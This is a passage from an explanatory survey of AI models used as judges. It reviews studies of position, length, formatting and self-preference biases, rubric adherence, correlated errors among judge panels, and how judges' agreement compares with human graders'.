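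The judge's average score was almost exactly the same as the three reviewers', but on a typical solution its score differed from their average by 10.8 points. By a similar rough calculation, one reviewer would differ from the average of the other two by about 14 points. On this evidence, the judge was about as close to the group as another person would have been.

The AI judge was more accurate about groups of solutions than about single ones. It scored people who used AI 15.7 points higher than those who worked alone, while human reviewers scored them about 14 points higher.

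The judge's scores correlated less with the human reviewers' scores on model-written solutions (0.64) than on human-written ones, including those written with AI help (0.76). For the score on whether the result was correct, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Nagl and colleagues also applied Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a judge can replace a human grader. GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions but against none on model-written ones, where the other five judges also did worse.

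The judge may have failed the test only because 15 model-written solutions were too little data to pass it. The correlation could also be lower because those solutions differed less in quality. But there are reasons to expect a real difference. Fluent writing can hide a missing step, and the judge disagreed with people most about results reached by a different route from the reference answer. Most of the text that AI judges grade comes from models, so a developer who has checked a judge only on human-written answers should check it again on the kind of answers it will grade.

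## What throws a judge off when the criterion is clear?

Even when a criterion is clear, a judge's verdict can depend on things the criterion doesn't mention, such as which answer came first or which model wrote each answer. Researchers test for these influences by changing one of them while keeping the quality of the answers the same. A judge can also fail to use its rubric, or lack the subject knowledge to apply it.

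### The order of the answers

A swap test needs no human labels. The judge compares the same two answers twice, once in each order. Swapping the answers can't change which is better, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

In Anand's pairwise experiment, a system won on average 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first than when the same answers came second. The shift reached 25 points for one system and was much smaller for others, so it doesn't cancel out when researchers compare systems. The average shift is larger than the typical published improvement in win rate, yet only about 16 percent of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

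*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench questions and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and the small model Qwen 3 8B 0.192. Anand's 8.6 points would be about 0.04 on this scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, so running them again would not have revealed their position bias.

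A judge can score low on this measure and still give many unstable verdicts, because a preference for the first answer on some pairs cancels a preference for the second on others. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. With one version of the prompt, GPT-OSS-120b picked whichever summary came first on 11 percent of pairs and whichever came second on 12 percent. The net bias was tiny, but order decided the verdict on 24 percent of pairs. For DeepSeek-V3.1, order decided the verdict on up to 53 percent. The judges had to choose between very similar summaries, so they may have used position as a tiebreaker.

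The favoured position also varies. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout that Zarei and colleagues tried, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. Norman and colleagues found a small bias of 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench, so a judge that passes a swap test on one task may fail it on another.

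The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, or to declare a tie when the verdicts differ. This treats both answers equally, but it makes the difference between them look smaller. Suppose one model's answers are always better, and a judge recognises this on 60 percent of pairs but picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40 percent. Averaging over both orders gives the better model a win rate of only 80 percent. *OSCAR* (2026) estimates how strongly a difference in quality affects each judge's verdicts. For Llama-4-Scout, averaging over both orders gave an estimate only 54 percent as large as one that accounted for position bias separately.

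Letting the judge answer "equal" can help, but not reliably by itself. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to a simple request for the better summary, verdicts changed with the order of the summaries more often in six of eight settings, partly because judges named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. The option worked better when the judge compared the summaries on each criterion and first wrote an analysis of both. For GPT-4o-mini in one layout, these two changes together cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 82 to 36 percent. But the judges then picked the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons, and called most of the rest equal. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell how many of those ties were correct.

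Order may also matter when a judge grades a single answer, because the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the scores so that each appears equally often in each position.

### Length and formatting

Zarei and colleagues wanted summaries a tenth as long as the article, but the models' first drafts often missed that target, and one model's drafts came within 10 percent of it only 7 percent of the time. When judges compared the first drafts, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more facts. The researchers then enforced the target with a program that counted the words and sent each summary back until it was close enough. With lengths nearly equal, the slightly longer summary won 57 percent.

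*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests the effect of length separately from content by expanding answers to nearly three times their length in a way that should not have improved them. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The paper tests formatting in the same way, by comparing identical content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points.

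| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The judges did respond to content. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, they chose the complete answer 88 to 100 percent of the time. Formatting had a larger effect than padding on most of them. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

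Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. But they used ordinary MT-Bench answers, which differ in many ways besides length, so a bias toward padding could be hard to detect. Soumik's test is better evidence about padding because it was designed to vary little else. A developer whose model has learned to write long answers should therefore not rely on the near-zero correlation.

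If length and layout are irrelevant to the purpose, developers can keep answers to a similar length and convert them to plain text before grading. They should also remove any notes about where an answer came from. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests judges by adding notes meant to suggest prestige or popularity while leaving the answer itself unchanged.

### A judge's own answers

A model that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

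Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they took pairs of equal answers by two other models, named one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times. The bias is the difference:

$$\beta=\rho_{\text{own}}-\rho_{\text{others}}$$

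| Judge | Picks its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Capable judges were not reliably fairer. Of the 13 models that could usually tell a good answer from a much worse one, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others' and three did neither. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that greater capability often came with more bias, but that is a stronger claim than the data support.

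The baseline corrects for judges that are easily swayed by order, since they rarely pick the same answer twice. Yang and colleagues say it also removes the effect of general tastes in style, but it can't do so fully. A judge that likes bullet points, and uses more of them than its rivals, would still appear to favour itself. The method also relies on two AI judges to decide which answers are equal. On deliberately difficult cases, their decisions matched human experts' 79.8 percent of the time.

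*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation, that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 398 and then has to choose between that answer and the correct one, 408. If it chooses 398, it may be favouring itself or just repeating its mistake. To find out which, the researchers replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge votes for the other model's answer just as often, it wasn't favouring its own.

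On average, this explained 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured in repeats of four earlier studies. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1-8B gave 39.1 percent of its vote to its own answers when they were worse, and only 6.8 points less to other models' worse answers. The results were similar when the other model had made the same mistake as the judge. Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. The judges were mainly models from 2024 or earlier, so the share of self-preference explained may differ for current ones.

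Judges can favour their own answers even when the author's name is hidden. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, report that leading judges can recognise their own unlabelled answers. Replacing a few words in an answer with synonyms reduced the bias, but paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse the improvement. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five qualities, then picked the answer that won on most of them. This cut the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5 percent on average, though one of them, LongCat-Flash-Chat, accounted for more than half of the reduction.

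The more direct remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the models it grades, but this can be hard to arrange. A graded model may have learned from text that the judge or a related model produced, and may then write in a style the judge favours. Researchers call this preference leakage. Tech Times notes that outsiders can rarely check for it because most developers don't disclose their training data.

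### Verdicts that don't follow the rubric

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict that has little to do with those scores. Feuer and colleagues measured this on Arena-Hard Auto, where judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They looked for the weights that best predict the overall verdict *o* from the five scores *f*:

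$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

*R*² is the share of the variation in verdicts that this formula explains. Feuer and colleagues also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way, and used whichever version explained more. The remaining share, 1 − *R*², is the variation that the judge's own criterion scores don't explain.

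| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2 percent |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6 percent |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9 percent |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5 percent |

These figures may overstate the problem. Judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge could properly give correctness more weight in mathematics than in poetry. A formula with the same weights for every question would count some of this variation as unexplained. The judges are also all old models by now. And because a judge could form a general impression and then choose criterion scores to match it, a low unexplained share doesn't prove that the grading was careful.

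The problem doesn't show up in the benchmark's published rankings. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into ratings like those used for chess players, and the criterion scores explained nearly all the variation in those ratings. Developers can avoid the problem by asking the judge only for criterion scores and having a program add them up with fixed weights, as HealthBench does.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tests whether the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged answers against HealthBench criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion, without showing it the question or the answer. On criteria held back from training, the classifier scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, even after they adjusted for the unequal numbers of "met" and "not met" verdicts.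 They found a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark outside medicine.

This association does not show that the wording causes the verdict, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers to a worried parent might say to see a doctor, while few might give the right dose for the child's weight. A classifier that learned this could predict many verdicts even if the judge had read every answer perfectly. Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench also depended partly on which criterion they were applying.

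Bagaria and colleagues therefore also tested whether the judge's verdict changed when the answer or the criterion did. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that did not, the verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. Another small model wrote the altered texts, so some pairs may not have been true opposites despite a manual check. Still, the results suggest that this judge often missed changes that should have reversed its verdict. They are weak evidence about larger judges such as GPT-4.1, but a developer can run the same test on any judge.

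### Grading what the judge can't solve

A criterion such as "The final answer is correct" is perfectly clear, but a judge without the answer has to work it out. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models this for questions with one right answer. The judge solves the problem itself, and its verdict depends on whether the two answers match. Suppose it solves a share *c* of problems with *k* possible answers, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If it passes only answers that match its own, then

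$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})=c,\qquad P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

A judge that solves 60 percent of four-choice questions would pass 60 percent of right answers and 13 percent of wrong ones. This assumes the judge and the model it grades make independent mistakes. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will pass more wrong answers.

Norman and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge matters for correctness. JudgeBench measures whether a judge picks the objectively correct answer, rather than the one people preferred, as in MT-Bench.

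| Judge | Matches the label on MT-Bench | Matches the label on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 percent | 96.4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 percent | 95.6 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 percent | 81.2 percent |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 percent | 66.7 percent |

The four judges perform about equally well on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench GPT-4o does only moderately better than random guessing. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people's preferences could choose one that often fails to identify the correct answer.

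The criterion "the proof is correct" is somewhat different, because a proof shows its steps. A judge may find a false step in a proof it could not have written, much as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. But the judge still needs to know enough mathematics to tell a harmless shortcut from a missing argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs graded by people, let graders mark undergraduate problems only if they were qualified to. It also had to define which omissions a correct proof could contain, since graders would otherwise have treated borderline cases inconsistently.

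A judge needs to know less when it has a reference answer, because it can compare two texts instead of solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that in mathematics, even a reference the judge wrote itself can help. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave graders official answers to legal questions, and two people without specialist legal training agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. An AI judge matched the human verdicts on 88.3 percent of answers. It passed about 3 percent of the wrong answers and failed 15 percent of the right ones, sometimes because an answer was accurate but less specific than the judge expected.

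A reference answer can also mislead the judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges with only a reference answer gave low scores to correct answers that the reference had left out. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all use the same incomplete reference. *GPBam* (2026), which covers German law exams, tells its judges to accept legally sound departures from the reference solution, but this requires the judges to know the law. It also tests the judges by having them grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If a judge gives the last two high scores, it is not assessing the legal reasoning.

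### What better wording can fix

Better wording helps when the rubric leaves its author's intent unclear. It can't supply knowledge the judge lacks, and it doesn't remove influences unrelated to the criterion's meaning.

| Fault | What wording can do | What procedure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order changes the verdict | Little | Run both orders and allow ties |
| Padding or formatting earns credit | Say whether length and layout count | Equalise length and remove formatting |
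| The judge favours its own answers | Little | Use an unrelated judge |
| The overall verdict ignores the criterion scores | State the weights | Have a program calculate the total |
| The verdict stays the same when the answer changes | Remove unclear wording | Test the judge on altered answers and replace it if it fails |
| The judge can't tell whether an answer is right | Define acceptable omissions | Add a reference answer or use a more capable judge |

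Soumik's comparison of remedies also suggests that a rubric is seldom enough by itself. Five combinations of judge and remedy significantly improved agreement with people on MT-Bench, and none relied on a rubric alone. Four had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, and the fifth used step-by-step reasoning. The largest gain was 11.5 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4 with a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both orders. Some of that gain may have come from counting verdicts that changed with the order as ties, since people had also called some of the pairs ties.

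## If several AI judges agree, are they right?

Several AI judges can return the same verdict even when the criterion is unclear or the verdict is wrong. While preparing the experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment*, the researchers tested judges on a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. One test answer consisted entirely of a follow-up question, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, models from different companies, both marked the criterion as met. Claude did so despite writing in its explanation that the answer should fail. A criterion that rewards an answer for not doing something makes this mistake more likely.

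### What a second judge adds

Adding judges helps to the extent that they make mistakes on different answers. Suppose three judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict on 80 percent of answers, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3+3(0.8^2)(0.2)=0.512+0.384=0.896$$

If the judges are always wrong on the same answers, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, just like one judge.

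| | Independent mistakes | Always wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6 percent | 80 percent |
| All three judges agree | 52 percent | 100 percent |
| Verdict is right when all three agree | 98.5 percent | 80 percent |

The panel that always agrees is the less accurate one. If judges with this error rate agreed on nearly everything, their agreement would suggest that they make the same mistakes.

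The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far AI judges fall short of this ideal. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

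Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of their unanimous verdicts.

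The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The correct answers were those chosen by a majority of 100 people, who can also be wrong. But on RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed answers, the nine judges again gave only about as much information as two independent judges.

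Some correlation between judges is unavoidable because hard questions are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped the items by how much people had disagreed about them, and this explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between how the judges scored and how independent judges would have scored. But the questions that are hard for AI models may not be the ones people disagree about, so difficulty could explain more of the gap.

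Using judges from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error pattern, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's performance and that of judges whose errors are independent.

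A panel can still be worthwhile. Kohli could identify the best judge only because the right answers were known. A developer without them might pick a poor judge. On the first dataset, the nine judges averaged about 67.5 percent, while the majority scored 72.0. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed any single one. In that study, adding a judge from a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt, because errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

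A panel of judges helps much less when a good single judge is available. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge panels that could be formed from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61 percent of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and it needed three times as many calls. When the judges debated instead of voting, no group was more accurate than its strongest member.

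Models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted a model that had the right answer.

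### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compares how closely AI judges agree with each other to how closely they agree with people. It covers 42 judges, including 27 trained or otherwise adapted versions of three models, on two benchmarks in Indian languages. In the most informative comparison, three people and five unadapted judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, all scored the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight languages.

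| Criterion | Judge with judge | Human with human | Judge with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

Each figure is the average correlation between two graders' scores. Linguistic acceptability means that a native speaker would find the text grammatical and natural. On this criterion, the judges agreed with one another as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Someone who saw only the first two columns might think the judges could replace the people.

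Random error in the human scores can't explain this, because it would lower the agreement among people too. If judges and people were responding to the same quality, each with some random error, the correlation between a judge and a person would be close to the other two, at about 0.36. Dividing the actual figure by the expected one is a standard way to correct for noise:

$$\frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{HH}}}=\frac{0.207}{\sqrt{0.356\times0.357}}\approx0.58$$

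This estimates the correlation between what the judges have in common and what the people have in common. The same calculation gives 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. The judges' shared standard was fairly close to the people's on task quality and much further from it on the other two criteria.

The researchers say the difference arises because task quality is the only criterion with a verifiable answer. That is plausible, but one criterion is little evidence for a general rule. Whether an answer contains invented claims is also a question of fact, although a judge without a reference may be unable to check it. The gap between how much the AI judges agreed with each other and how much they agreed with humans also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

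An example from the health benchmark suggests what the judges may have missed. A user asked how to complain about a local clinic that demanded money for every service. The judges favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint. People also wanted the answer to recognise that the user might fear retaliation and still depend on the clinic, and to suggest help from community health workers or a group complaint. The researchers picked this example and three others by hand, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

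### Scoring judges and people against the same reference

A common way of testing judges can hide this gap. Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several people, but each person with just one other. Averaging removes some of the random error from human scores, which makes the average easier for the judge to match. On task quality, the judges' correlation with people rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when they are compared with the average of all three people. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the judges were better than human graders.

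For a fair comparison, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* leaves one person out and averages the other two. It then compares both the judge and the person left out with that average, and repeats this for each of the three people. The paper reports the results as angles, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. The cosines of those angles give these approximate correlations:

| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | Unlimited judges (estimate) | One person |
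|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging several judges helped on every criterion because it removed their individual quirks. On task quality, two judges were enough to match one person. On linguistic acceptability, even an unlimited number of similar judges would probably fall short of one person, because averaging cannot remove a preference that all the judges share. The paper draws the same conclusion for hallucinations, but the shortfall there, extrapolated from five judges, is only about 0.01 and could easily be zero.

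### Judges built differently make the same mistakes

The judges in these studies were all language models that generate text. If that is why they share mistakes, a judge with a different design might make different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with "decision models" such as Jev, which return only probabilities. They compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge graded the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, drawn from seven public benchmarks with material that included student essays, chatbot conversations and chemistry answers.

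Seven of the nine datasets mostly used scales with several levels. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of the seven. The three language models gave exactly the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts on those 84 cases, or 96.0 percent.

Judges that are all strict will often give the same low score even if their mistakes on particular answers are unrelated. To account for this, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and the same human label. Based on those counts, the models' mistakes would have matched Jev's in 50.3 percent of verdicts if they were independent.

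The 96 percent applies only to Jev's most confident mistakes. Across all of Jev's mistakes, the language models repeated between 58 and 68 percent, depending on the dataset. If their errors were independent of Jev's, they would be expected to repeat 27 to 54 percent. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8 percent of the confident mistakes. The result was similar for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, with 86.5 percent repeated compared with the 47.9 percent expected from independent errors.

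Shared training data could be one cause. The Decider is a trained version of the language model Qwen, and some of its training examples were labeled by an OpenAI model. The developers of Jev and the three language models have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't check how much of it overlaps.

These shared mistakes limit the accuracy of a popular way to save money, in which a cheap judge grades everything and passes the cases it is unsure of to a more expensive one. The combination can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge is sometimes right where the other is wrong. When Jev went first and an inexpensive language model took the uncertain cases, the combination often cut costs by more than half, but it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight. A panel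 of the three language models also missed nearly all of Jev's confident mistakes. Its middle verdict was the same wrong answer as Jev's on 82 of the 84.

But a "mistake" here means a departure from the human label, and people often disagreed about these cases. Of the 84 confident mistakes, 72 came from datasets with several human graders per answer, and the graders were unanimous on only 10 of those. The evidence from HealthBench is stronger because physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident mistakes that Rao and Callison-Burch examined there. The language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, when about 10 would be expected if the judges were independent.

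### Making judges agree by rewriting the rubric

If judges disagree because a rubric is unclear, rewriting the unclear parts should make them agree more with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* tests whether it also makes them agree more with people. Five judges, three of them Claude models, graded a set of practice answers separately on each clause of the rubrics. The researchers selected the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of the clauses for each quality and never more than five. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using the disputed answers and the judges' explanations. If the judges had all passed one practice answer and all failed another, the new clause could include both as examples. Neither the selection nor the rewriting used human scores.

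Adding detail or examples to any clause might make judges agree more. As a control, the researchers therefore had the same model, with the same instructions, rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those not selected. If both versions had raised agreement equally, finding the disputed clauses would have had no benefit.

| News summaries from SummEval | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Rank correlation with experts |
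|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha, the judges' agreement with each other, by 0.069 (95 percent interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting other clauses chosen at random left it almost unchanged. So the judges' disagreements pointed to wording that they read differently. But their agreement with experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021), though a small gain or loss is still possible. The judges matched experts better after the random rewriting than after the rewriting of disputed clauses, but that difference was also too small to be sure of.

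This is probably because the model had no way to know which reading the experts had in mind. If graders of medical advice take "is safe" to mean safe for the child, and a model rewrites it to mean useless to a poisoner, the judges may agree perfectly while answering the wrong question. Disagreement among judges can show where a rubric needs clarifying, but someone who knows the rubric's purpose has to clarify it. The judges may also have agreed more easily because a Claude model did the rewriting and three of the five judges were Claude models.

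The other two datasets showed no clear effect. On HealthBench, alpha fell by 0.012. The rewriting changed only 5 of 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15 percent of the cases, so even a useful change might have been hard to detect. On USR, a set of chatbot conversations, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for an effect. Agreement with people did not detectably improve on either dataset.

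### What if the people are wrong?

All three studies treat human verdicts as the standard, but people make mistakes too and often disagree with one another. They may also follow conventions that the written criterion leaves out. An AI judge that applies the criterion literally would then disagree with the human label without having misread anything.

The essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study show how this could happen. Trained raters scored essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12, and the judges read a version of the criteria that described the top level as "native-like facility". The raters probably compared the essays with those of other learners, while the judges may have compared them with the work of native speakers. Jev and the three language models matched the human label on only 13 to 30 percent of the scores, and nearly all their wrong scores were too low. If the labels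 had contained random errors, some of the judges' scores would have been too high and others too low. When the researchers added one level to every score the judges gave, the judges matched 47 to 60 percent of the labels, compared with 51 percent agreement between one rater and the other.

But missing conventions may not be the full explanation. The Decider read the same criteria and matched 47 to 51 percent of the labels without any adjustment, so a judge using these criteria doesn't have to score low. Nothing known about the Decider's training explains why it did better.

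Sometimes the AI judges were plainly right when most of the human graders were wrong. Two of three human graders rated an answer "entirely accurate" although it said that LED televisions create their images with light-emitting diodes. They are LCD televisions with LED lighting behind the screen. Two of three graders also gave the top rating to an answer saying that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's main comparison rated both answers only partly accurate, so these correct objections count as mistakes in the official accuracy figures.

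In other cases, the right verdict is unclear. One criterion was whether a chatbot's reply made good use of a given fact, but for 18 replies the dataset contained no fact. The human graders passed all 18, and Jev failed 16. "Not applicable" would have made more sense than either verdict.

These explanations predict different results, so experiments could tell them apart:

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
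|---|---|
| Random error in the human labels | The average of more human graders moves towards the judges' verdicts |
| Conventions missing from the criterion | Untrained people who read only the criterion give the judges' verdicts |
| A bias that the judges share | Untrained people who read only the criterion give the original graders' verdicts |
| Factual mistakes by the original graders | Experts who check the facts, without seeing any earlier verdict, side with the judges |

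Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the test with untrained readers and propose showing the judges example essays for each level. Examples would be useful in practice, but they would be weaker evidence about the cause, since they could either teach a judge a missing convention or correct a bias. Nobody has run these tests on the disputed cases. More than one explanation may be true, and the essay scores and the factual errors may have different causes.

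### How to use agreement between judges

Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. The majority of Kohli's nine judges was correct on 90.9 percent of the items where all nine agreed, and on 63.1 percent of the others. A person who reviewed only the items that split the judges, about two thirds of the total, would have seen roughly 90 percent of the majority's errors. They would have missed the other 29, which were in unanimous verdicts.

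When AI judges agree, the result does not depend much on which of them did the grading, which is a form of reliability. Their agreement is weaker evidence that a criterion is clear, because judges with similar training may all interpret a phrase the same way even if people understand it in several ways.

To find out whether the judges are also right, a developer needs to compare their scores with human verdicts on some of the answers, separately for each criterion. Together, the five judges in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* could replace a human judge on task quality but probably not on linguistic acceptability, even though they scored the same answers on both. The sample should include answers on which the judges agree, because mistakes that all of them make appear only there.

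## Which ways of writing criteria make grading more consistent?

Suppose a hospital wants parents to be able to follow its chatbot's advice about a child's bumped head easily, and proposes the criterion "Explains clearly". One grader might look for simple words and another for a sensible order. The hospital could split the criterion, change its scale, describe each score, add examples or background, or let the judge decline to answer. Any of these changes could make the criterion more objective, but some would also make it more arbitrary.

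### Splitting a quality into parts

The hospital might replace "Explains clearly" with "Uses words that a parent without medical training would know", "Puts the most urgent step first" and "Gives a reason for each step". Graders would agree more often, because they would all be looking for the same things. The first two criteria are well justified, since a frightened parent may not look up a word or read to the end. The third is partly arbitrary, because a parent can follow "Call an ambulance if he vomits again" without knowing why. The list also misses some faults, such as advice that contradicts itself.

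The number of questions in a checklist depends on the instructions for writing it. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), a model wrote checklists for 754 inputs under several different instructions, and the average length ranged from 2.3 to 7.0 questions.

Many tools split criteria by default. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), CheckEval, a checklist method from 2024, "decomposes, diversifies, and filters" a few broad criteria into a checklist. *AutoChecklist* (2026) argues that yes-or-no questions avoid the position bias of comparisons and the subjectivity of scores. But any method that grades one answer at a time avoids that bias, and "Is it clear?" is as subjective with a yes or no as with a score out of ten.

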